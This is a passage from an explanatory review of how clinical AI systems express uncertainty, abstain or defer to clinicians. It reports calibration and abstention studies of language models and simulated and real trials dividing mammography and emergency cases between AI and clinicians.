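Developers can also retrain the language model itself. Miller's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* describes CURA, a method that trains models to be more uncertain about predictions that are likely to be wrong. The original models often assigned almost no uncertainty to their predictions of patients' risks from clinical notes. CURA improved calibration on five such tasks with three models, without making the models worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients.

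### Clinical questions in eleven specialties

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) used 1,810 multiple-choice questions to compare the methods that need no trained head. The questions covered six common specialties, such as cardiology, and five that benchmarks often neglect, such as occupational therapy. They also sorted the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic tests, definitions, procedures and other.

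The ten open models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B), and two biomedical models (Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B). The "B" in each name stands for billions of parameters, a measure of model size.

Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers per question, had the best overall combination of calibration and ability to separate right from wrong answers. It worked well for nearly every model, including the smallest. Most single-answer methods did poorly on both measures. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models, but neither reasoning nor biomedical models had consistently better uncertainty scores than general ones.

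Semantic entropy was also easier to calculate here than it would be in a clinic, because the software could group answers by the option the model had chosen. With free text, it would have to determine whether two differently worded diagnoses mean the same thing.

Both accuracy and the reliability of the scores varied with specialty and question type. DeepSeek-R1-70B correctly answered 93% of clinical psychology questions but only 31% of speech and language pathology questions, where guessing would give 25%. A hospital that chose one confidence threshold using all specialties together could therefore accept far more errors in some departments than in others.

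### How much image work a model could take on

A *vision-language model* answers written questions about images. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, asked what share of these answers a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate among the accepted answers below a set limit. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv, they chose thresholds that met the limit with 95% confidence.

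The study tested nine confidence scores on five models: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-14B, Gemma-3-27B, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and DeepSeek-VL2. The table shows the best result for a single threshold shared by all five models, with an error limit of 20% and confidence scores that were not trained on medical data.

| Question set | Average accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray) | 60.9% | 11.5% |
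| GMAI-MMBench (over 40 clinical tasks) | 47.2% | 7.1% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology) | 39.5% | 0% |

A hospital would normally use one model and could choose a threshold for that model alone. With its own threshold, each of the three most accurate models could answer about half the questions on SLAKE (47.8% to 54.6%). But a 20% error limit is high for answers that nobody reviews, and no shared threshold met a 10% limit on any of the question sets.

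Labelled local cases can help. A hospital can use all of them to choose the threshold, or use half to retrain the confidence head and half to choose the threshold. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, retraining raised the share of accepted answers from 6.8% to 37.6% for the same type of head across the five models. With 500 questions, one model did far better without retraining (48.7% compared with 5.1%), because its original score was already good and splitting the labels left too few to support a threshold.

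These guarantees cover new questions about images like those in the test, and SLAKE has nearly 12 questions per image. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues required the guarantee to hold for new images, the figure fell from 37.6% to 30.6%.

The confidence scores can also fail to show that a model ignored the image. The investigators replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and examined the answers that stayed the same. On GMAI-MMBench, none of the trained heads assigned these answers lower confidence. The only score that fell was one based on the model's probability that its own answer was true.

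### Accurate models that answer anyway

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise when they should not answer. They removed the most informative detail from medical exam questions and added an option to abstain. On one set of 1,000 questions, GPT-4.1 was right 82% of the time when the questions were complete. With the detail missing, it was right 65% of the time and never abstained.

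Some of those answers may have been reasonable, since the remaining details were often enough to find the right option. Human reviewers therefore checked 49 of the altered questions and judged abstaining appropriate for 38. Qwen models abstained on only five of the 38. The instructions may have contributed, because they stated that one option was correct and told the models to do their best to select it.

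A high abstention rate does not show that a model abstains on the right questions. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 66% of the questions with a missing detail, but also on 56% of the complete ones.

Removing the correct option from a multiple-choice question is a cleaner test of abstention, because every remaining answer is wrong. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* and offered "I abstain" as a choice. The models rarely chose it, even when the question was hidden. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, also found that leading models still picked an answer after the correct one was removed.

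Other benchmarks penalize wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a radiology test in which a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number and "I don't know" scores zero. Claude Fable 5 led on this measure, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy. A confident answer still gains points on average whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, so a hospital that considers errors much worse than referrals would need a larger penalty.

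The most recent scores come from Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which tested 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 73.5. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 came next at 68.5 to 71.1, but the differences between the top five could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Testoni and Calixto tested, scored −116.6, which is worse than escalating every patient. Results for such older models are a poor guide to current ones. The benchmark's own developers produced the ranking, and one of their six scoring rules failed its final validation.

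### Deciding, asking or deferring

When a model abstains, the patient may need a clinician, or the model may only need one more fact. The clinic cannot tell which from the abstention alone. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave models a separate option for each.

The study used 50 synthetic patients and tested the model on each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the patient's information revealed, for a total of 200 cases. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician, but it was not told how much information was still hidden. If it asked, it chose one question from a list, received the answer from the patient's record, and then had to give a diagnosis or defer.

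At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information 80% of the time when it had a quarter of the record, and 50% of the time when it had the whole record and there was nothing left to ask. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of situations once it had three quarters of the record. GPT 5.6 Terra, which ran with its reasoning switched off, deferred more often than Gemini.

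Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen asked useful questions by comparing its questions with randomly chosen ones in 105 situations. Asking its own questions may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis (68% of the time, compared with 57% after random questions), although this difference could be due to chance. The diagnoses were no more accurate after its own questions (65% correct) than after random ones (67%).

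They also ran Qwen on the same situations with only two options, to diagnose or abstain:

| Outcome | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

Adding the option to ask questions led to 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. The test setup explains part of the loss, since in 25 of the 92 situations without a diagnosis, Qwen asked a question when there was no information left to reveal. In a clinic, someone could tell the model that no more information was available, and it could then decide.

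The effect on errors also depended on how much information Qwen had. Wrong diagnoses fell by seven with the full record but rose by five when information was missing, which is when asking should help most. The synthetic records have no label for the best action, so the study cannot show how often asking or deferring was the right choice.

### Choosing the moment during an emergency call

In an emergency, information arrives even without a request from the software, which has to decide when to name a diagnosis. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow the transcript of an emergency encounter and, after every two utterances, either defer or name one of 35 diagnoses.

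The training dialogues had a final diagnosis but no label for the moment when it became clear. To estimate that moment, the investigators had another model attempt a diagnosis eight times at each point in the dialogue. They took the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which at least six of the eight attempts were correct at every point until the end. DoC first learned to defer before that point and to give the diagnosis after it.

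A second round of training rewarded early, correct and stable diagnoses. In the accuracy part of the reward, a correct first diagnosis earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4.5 and never giving one lost 1.5. On these points alone, giving a diagnosis scores better on average than never giving one if it has more than about a 55% chance of being right.

DoC's first diagnosis averaged 76.7% accuracy over three training runs when tested on transcripts of 60 simulated emergency calls. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, which were given only instructions and had reasoning switched off, scored 82.8% and 75.0%. The investigators also compared one run of DoC with a clinician certified as an emergency medical technician, who read the same transcripts in the same steps.

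| Measure | DoC | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after 30% of the dialogue | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Share of the dialogue before the first diagnosis | 22.0% | 19.2% |
| Correct after the full dialogue | 80.0% | 90.0% |

One clinician's results are very weak evidence about clinicians in general. The gap is only four correct first diagnoses (45 compared with 41), and another clinician might have waited longer or known some of the conditions better. Measuring how much clinicians vary would require more clinicians, not more dialogues. This clinician also worked from a transcript and could not see the patient's skin colour or the monitor.

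The same clinician later rated DoC's output as helpful in 35 dialogues, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. The clinician could see the correct diagnosis while rating, which may have influenced the ratings. The clinician never used DoC while making a diagnosis, so the study does not measure whether its advice helps.

### Passing on the reasons for doubt

DoC gives no explanation when it defers. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) introduces a *guided deferral* system that reads radiology reports and classifies whether a disorder is present. It passes uncertain cases to a person, along with the arguments on each side.

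For example, one spinal MRI report described a narrowed opening pressing on a nerve but did not name the condition, foraminal stenosis. The system estimated a 60% probability of the diagnosis, listing the narrowing as the main reason for it and the missing term as the main reason against it.

The system combines the probability the model writes in its answer with a trained head that uses the model's internal activations, both described above. The language model was Tulu V2 13B, which Strong and colleagues trained on filtered answers from the 70B version. On 540 decisions from spinal MRI reports, the written probabilities had a calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for the trained head. About 95% of the labels were negative, which makes a low error easier to reach. When the researchers weighted the less common probabilities more heavily, the errors were 0.23 for the written probabilities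 and 0.08 for the trained head.

In the pilot, 20 biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders classified the 30 most uncertain cases. They saw the model's guidance and could change their answer only if they had disagreed with the model. All 20 became more accurate, and on average their final answers were more accurate than the model's. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply following it.

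Every group in the pilot that was told the model disagreed also saw the reasons, so the value of the reasons cannot be separated from the value of learning about the disagreement. Participants also had no chance to correct mistakes they shared with the model. Radiologists or spinal surgeons might gain less, since they would probably make fewer errors to begin with.

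## Combined accuracy when AI and clinicians divide the cases

A hospital that divides cases between software and clinicians needs to know how accurate the two are together. Most studies estimate this as *simulated team accuracy*. Investigators take old cases with known outcomes, run the AI on them and apply the routing rule. They count the AI's answer for each case it keeps, and look up the clinician's original decision for each case it hands over. No clinician reads anything new. For sensitivity, the sum is

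team sensitivity = P(AI keeps the case and is right | diseased) + P(AI defers and the clinician was right | diseased)

Specificity is the same sum for healthy patients.

### Combining old decisions

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai, an open model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 screening mammograms from one US health system. In one simulation, they had the AI dismiss every examination with a risk score of 0.20 or less and used the radiologists' recorded decisions for the rest.

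| | Cancers | Cancers radiologists had recalled | Healthy women | Healthy women radiologists had recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the AI | 223 | 141 | 84,997 | 5,803 |
| Left to radiologists | 641 | 575 | 28,368 | 3,373 |
| Total | 864 | 716 | 113,365 | 9,176 |

The radiologists alone found 716 of 864 cancers (a sensitivity of 82.9%), with a specificity of 91.9%. The simulated team found only 575 (66.6%), but its specificity was 97.0% and radiologists read 75% fewer examinations. Bernstein and colleagues used this threshold to illustrate their method, not to recommend it.

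The calculation assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions on a shorter list with a higher proportion of cancers. Of the examinations left for them, 2.2% show cancer, compared with 0.76% of the full list. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists reading such a list might find more cancers but also recall more healthy women. Researchers have tested this assumption in separate experiments. The calculation also assumes that nobody overrules the AI on the cases it keeps.

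Dividing cases between an AI and a clinician can be more accurate than using either alone, even if the AI is less accurate overall, provided the AI does better than the clinician on the cases it keeps. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) modelled this for several mammography datasets. When the AI and radiologists were closely matched, dividing the cases could be more accurate than either alone. When the AI was far better, dividing the cases improved on the radiologists but not on the AI alone, as happened with CoDoC and the two most accurate tuberculosis systems.

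### Decision referral in German breast screening

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed *decision referral*, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest. In German screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and suspicious findings then go to a consensus conference. The system would assist one radiologist before the conference.

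The AI gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and applies two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the AI fills in a normal report. If it is above the upper threshold, a "safety net" warns the radiologist, unless the radiologist has already marked the examination as suspicious. The radiologist reads the examinations in between without any AI output. The system has no separate uncertainty score.

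The investigators had 1,193,197 examinations from eight screening sites. They developed the AI on data from six sites and kept the other two for an external test, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. They chose the thresholds on separate validation data. In the main setting, the lower threshold gave the AI a sensitivity of 97% and the upper one a specificity of 98%. These are the external results, weighted to match an ordinary screening population:

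| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI triaged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | Not applicable |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more triage and fewer warnings | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, less triage and more warnings | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but referral in the main setting achieved 2.6 percentage points higher sensitivity and 1.0 point higher specificity than the radiologist, because the AI did much better on the examinations it classified with high confidence (an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.951 overall). The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every prefilled report and every warning, including the wrong ones.

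Combined accuracy depends on the safety net as well as the triage. With the triage rate held at 63.0%, more frequent safety-net warnings raised sensitivity from 88.4% to 90.6% but lowered specificity from 95.0% to 93.7%.

The study counted only cancers that screening had detected, so it excluded *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, and any others that both readers had missed. Double reading therefore has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the radiologist's 87.2% is a share of the cancers the two readers found together. That figure implies that about a quarter of the cancers were flagged by only one reader. The safety net raised sensitivity by catching cancers that one reader had missed and the other had found. The 2.6-point gain is therefore relative to a single reader, and a programme that already has two readers would not find more cancers by this measure.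 The study also could not show whether the AI would have found the cancers that both readers missed.

Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study and employed four of its six authors. It also helped collect and analyse the data and prepare the manuscript, although the authors from outside the company controlled the data. Some of the same researchers later took part in PRAIM, an observational study of routine screening that Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

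### A separate uncertainty score in Dutch screening

Verboom and colleagues (2025) had their system estimate both the probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability was. According to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI made the recall decision only when that uncertainty was low. Two radiologists read all the other examinations as usual.

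The investigators simulated this on 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht, with 332 screen-detected cancers and 34 interval cancers. They chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on data from the other half. The best of several uncertainty measures they compared was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region of the mammogram. Because there are only two possible answers, a threshold on this entropy works much like a pair of thresholds on the average probability.

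Radiologists still read 61.9% of examinations. In the simulation, the AI and radiologists together recalled 23.6 women and detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for standard double reading. (These detection rates do not match the cancer counts, since 332 in 41,469 is 8.0 per 1,000, but the comparison still holds if the investigators calculated both rates the same way.) The AI's AUC was 0.96 for certain predictions and 0.87 for uncertain ones.

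When interval cancers are included, double reading no longer has a sensitivity of 100%. RSNA gives 88.9% for double reading and 85.4% for the AI when it was certain. But the test half had only about 17 interval cancers, too few to show whether the AI would catch more of them than radiologists do. The AI missed one screen-detected cancer when it was certain, an early, non-invasive one that appeared as calcifications. One of the two original radiologists had also read that mammogram as normal.

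In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto reported Verboom's comment that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. The simulation accounts for this because it uses the radiologists' actual decisions on those examinations. The result also depends on two radiologists reading each of them. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in the United States, where a single radiologist reads most mammograms.

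In the simulation, the AI alone would have recalled 19% of the women sent for further tests. Verboom suggested that women might find it more acceptable if radiologists checked these recalls too. That would add little work, since there would be between four and five such recalls per 1,000 examinations.

### The AITIC trial

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a related approach on new patients in the AITIC trial, published as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). The trial included 31,301 women who had routine screening in Spain between March 2022 and January 2024. Every examination was assessed in two ways in parallel. In one, two radiologists read it independently without AI. In the other, the AI classified low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

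The trial used Transpara 1.7 to triage examinations by risk score, with no separate measure of uncertainty. Radiologists read every examination except those the software put in the low-risk category. The AI never recalled a woman by itself.

| Outcome | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist workload | | | −63.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% |
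| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% |

Among the 31,301 women, this comes to about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13%. The trial had set a limit on how much recalls could rise, and the AI strategy did not meet it. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it did, but the trial's abstract states the opposite.)

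Triage cannot explain the additional cancers, because dismissing an examination can only miss a cancer that radiologists would have found. The gain must come from how radiologists read the remaining examinations, which contained a higher share of cancers and which they read with AI support. The simulations by Leibig and Verboom included neither influence. The gain also depended on the type of image. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3%. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, both stayed about the same, while workload fell by 65.5%.

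The paired design compares detection precisely, but it cannot compare interval cancers between the strategies. If standard reading finds a cancer that the AI dismissed, the woman is treated and the cancer never appears as an interval cancer. A cancer that both strategies miss counts equally against both. Comparing interval cancers requires separate groups of women, as in a randomised trial of AI-supported reading with 105,934 participants. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without.

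Under the AITIC strategy, no radiologist would see the dismissed examinations. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the investigators as calling for automated image quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme adopts the strategy.

### Respiratory failure, with either side going first

The order in which the AI and the clinician see a case can also matter. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) examined acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. Nine physicians had rated chest X-rays for signs of it on a scale from 1 to 8, where 4 and 5 meant they were unsure. The investigators converted the AI's probabilities to the same scale and simulated several ways of combining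 them with the physicians' ratings on 414 X-rays from 115 patients.

| Strategy | Accuracy | X-ray readings by physicians, per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100 |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0 |
| Physician first, AI decides when the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100 |
| AI first, physician decides when the AI is unsure | 86.9% | 21 |
| Second physician decides when the first disagrees with the AI | 87.1% | 123 |
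| Weighted average of both ratings | 87.1% | 100 |

The gain in accuracy from deferring cases is the share of cases deferred multiplied by the difference between the physicians' accuracy and the AI's on those cases. The AI was unsure about 20.8% of X-rays. On these, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%, so the gain is about 0.208 × 10.2, or 2.1 percentage points. The difference was larger on the X-rays the physicians were unsure about, where the AI was right 79.4% of the time and the physicians 62.6%, but these were only 5.6% of the total. A few physicians were often confident and wrong, so a system that helps only when they ask would miss many of their errors.

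The two most accurate strategies improved on the AI-first strategy by only 0.2 points and needed about five or six times as many readings. However, the AI-first strategy was significantly better than the physician alone for only three of the nine physicians.

Farzaneh and colleagues treated the majority view of the other physicians who had read each X-ray as the correct answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with other physicians. On the 25% of X-rays where at least two of those physicians disagreed with the majority, even a perfect reader could be marked wrong. The researchers also note that physicians might have rated their certainty differently if they had known that an AI would take over the uncertain cases.

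### Hiding the AI's output in emergency care

A system can also keep the clinician in charge of every case and hide the AI's predictions when they are likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. One AI predicted at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. A separate "auditor" model hid predictions that seemed likely to be wrong or uncertain.

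The records showed what clinicians had decided without the AI, so the investigators used rules to simulate how clinicians would respond to it. The simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if it meant the patient was sicker than they had thought. They always accepted such a warning for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, with the best of three auditors in the last column.

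| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians shown some predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Clinicians were better than the AI at discharge decisions. Seeing every prediction made them much worse, and hiding some of the predictions removed most or all of that decline. At triage, the AI was better, and hiding its output lost part of the benefit. The loss was greater with an artificial AI that was right 95% of the time. At Vanderbilt, showing all of its triage predictions gave an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.842 for the best auditor. A hospital would therefore need to know whether clinicians or the AI are better at a task before hiding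 any predictions. In Boston, it would have done best at discharge without AI.

These results depend heavily on the acceptance rules, although Brown and colleagues got similar results when they varied the 20% rate. Real clinicians might also start to treat a missing prediction as information. The outcomes are an imperfect standard for judging triage, because correctly rating a patient as urgent may prevent the need for intensive care, and the rating then counts as a false alarm.

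### AI for cases where the radiologist is unsure

In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) used AI only when the radiologist was unsure. Four radiologists in Iran, with two to five years of mammography experience, each read 300 cases, first without AI and then with it. In one scenario, the AI's answer replaced the radiologist's in every uncertain case.

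"Uncertain" meant that the radiologists had chosen category 0 or 3 of BI-RADS, the standard scale for mammogram reports, not that they had rated their own confidence. Category 0 means the assessment is incomplete, and category 3 means a finding is probably benign but needs early follow-up. Both lead to action in ordinary practice. In the Dutch data, for example, one woman was recalled because both radiologists had chosen category 0, and she had cancer.

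The size of the benefit depends on how these uncertain readings count:

| Measure | Treatment of uncertain readings | Radiologist alone | AI decides uncertain cases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Not considered | 54.8% | 70.5% | 15.7 points |
| Sensitivity | Considered | 67.3% | 70.5% | 3.2 points |
| Specificity | Not considered | 83.6% | 91.1% | 7.5 points |
| Specificity | Considered | 87.3% | 91.1% | 3.8 points |

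The smaller gain in sensitivity could be due to chance (*p* = 0.1). Both gains in specificity were statistically significant. The paper's abstract lists the specificity of 91.1% under a different scenario, which used the more severe of the AI's and the radiologist's opinions. That scenario had the highest sensitivity, 83.9%, but its specificity was 81.5%.

This arrangement doesn't reduce the number of cases radiologists read, because they must read every case to find the ones they are unsure about. The benefit may also be smaller for experienced radiologists in real screening. One in five test cases had cancer, and the investigators excluded cases that experts had put in category 3. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that AI outperforms radiologists in reader studies like this one but performs about as well as they do when compared with their past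 decisions in consecutive screening examinations.

### Accuracy, workload and the choice of reference standard

In mammography, workload savings have been larger and more consistent than gains in accuracy. The table also includes *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian simulation of 122,969 examinations in which the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and dismissed those scoring 5 or lower.

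| Study | Cancers found | False alarms or recalls | Readings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, simulated, one reader | Sensitivity from 87.2% to 89.8% | Specificity from 93.4% to 94.3% | 63.0% of that reader's |
| Netherlands, simulated | From 6.7 to 6.6 per 1,000 | Recalls from 2.39% to 2.36% | 38.1% |
| Norway, simulated | From 6.1 to 6.0 per 1,000 | Recalls from 3.2% to 2.6% | 50% |
| Spain, AITIC trial | From 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 | Recalls from 4.8% to 5.5% | 63.6% |

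The German saving of 63.0% applies to one reader's work, so it is 31.5% of the programme's if the other reader carries on as before. At Norway's detection rate, for every 10,000 women, the reader with the reduced workload would do about 6,300 fewer readings, flag about 100 fewer healthy women and find one or two more cancers. The saving in time may be smaller than the saving in readings, because the dismissed mammograms may be the quickest to read. Verboom called for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure the effect on reading time.

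The choice of reference standard can reverse a small change in accuracy. In the Norwegian simulation, dismissing half of the examinations would have lost about 12 screen-detected cancers, but the strategy would also have sent some examinations with interval cancers to the consensus meeting. If the meeting had recalled all of those women, detection would have risen to 6.3 per 1,000, a gain of about 25 cancers over double reading. This is an upper limit, since the meeting might have dismissed some of those examinations.

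At a fixed threshold, the reference standard does not affect workload. The rule in the first table of this section saves 75% of readings, but the number of cancers missed is 223, 141 or 121, depending on how they are counted. The AI dismissed 223 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141. The figure of 121 is based on the assumption that radiologists with a shorter list would find 30% of the 66 cancers they had missed among the remaining examinations.

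A hospital is more likely to set a limit on missed cancers and then choose the threshold, in which case the assumption also determines the workload. The table below shows the largest reduction in workload with no overall increase in missed cancers, calculated from the counts published by Bernstein and colleagues for thresholds in steps of 0.01.

| Previously missed cancers that radiologists would now find | Threshold | Readings saved |
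|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

Nobody knows the true percentage, and the investigators present theirs as hypothetical. At the 0.20 threshold, the team would miss 75 more cancers than radiologists did alone, even if radiologists found all 66 of the cancers they had missed among the remaining examinations.

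## What clinicians do with flagged and unflagged cases

The simulations in which AI and clinicians divide the work assume that clinicians read a case the same way whether or not the software has flagged it. But clinicians may spend more time on a flagged case than it needs, or find disease that isn't there. They may also read an unflagged case less carefully and miss disease that the AI missed too.

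Accuracy, reading time and agreement with the AI can each change without the others. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A clinician disagrees with it on 20, including eight of its ten errors, and so gets 86 right. A confidence mark then reduces the disagreements to ten. If those ten are the AI's errors, the clinician gets all 100 right. If only two are errors, the clinician gets 84 right. Agreement rises from 80% to 90% in both cases, so a study that reports only agreement cannot show whether the mark helped.

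### PRAIM, decision referral in routine screening

In the PRAIM study, 12 German breast screening sites used decision referral in routine practice between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann and colleagues analysed the examinations of 461,818 women, read by 119 radiologists. Radiologists could open each examination in their usual software or in a viewer with AI support. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer, and the other 201,079 women formed the control group.

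As in the earlier simulation of decision referral, the software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal", reserved safety-net alerts for the most suspicious and left the uncertain ones untagged. But radiologists still read every examination and could overrule the AI.

| AI's assessment | Share of the AI group | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 59.4% | 16 seconds |
| Untagged | 39.1% | 30 seconds |
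| Safety net | 1.5% | 99 seconds |

These times do not show how much time the tags saved. The investigators could measure reading time only in the AI viewer, and a plainly normal mammogram is probably quick to read without a tag. The viewer also offered a list of only the normal-tagged examinations so that readers could go through them quickly, one after another. The 99 seconds for safety-net cases includes any second look after an alert.

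The safety net was triggered for 3,959 examinations in the AI group, and the alert appeared for the 2,233 in which the radiologist had seen nothing suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, roughly twice the share among all recalled women, so there is little sign of over-reading. According to the paper, these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also cancers, but the investigators plan to look for these in two to three years of follow-up.

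After adjustment for differences between the groups, the results were:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Relative difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form that may never cause harm. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The detection rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. The benefit to patients therefore depends on how many of these early cancers would have become dangerous.

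### Did radiologists relax on examinations tagged normal?

The AI also assessed the control group's examinations, but the usual software did not display the results. Examinations that the AI classified as normal can therefore be compared between the two groups. The counts below are not adjusted for differences between the radiologists.

| Examinations the AI considered normal | AI group | Control group |
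|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among these examinations instead of 20. The tag could have caused this by making radiologists less careful, but the numbers are so small that the gap is close to what chance could produce. Some radiologists may also have switched to their usual software after noticing something suspicious, which would have moved those cancers into the control group. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, the 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after an alert.

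Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may have reduced false alarms by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The unadjusted counts do not support this, since radiologists recalled a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group. They recalled 1,905 women with a "normal" tag and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the whole AI group. When the investigators recalculated the results as if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection was still 16.7% higher and recalls 15.0% lower than in the control group.

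### Why the choice of viewer limits the conclusions

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they chose which software to use. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This put more of the cancers in the control group, which would make unaided radiologists appear to detect more. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists chose the AI viewer for 61.7% of one kind of examination and 66.8% of another, the unadjusted detection rates could differ by 13.6% even if AI had no effect.

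The investigators had not expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis plan. They weighted each examination so that the two groups matched on who had read the examinations and whether the AI had tagged them normal. As a check, they ran the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should produce only a small difference if the method works. The difference was 0.8%.

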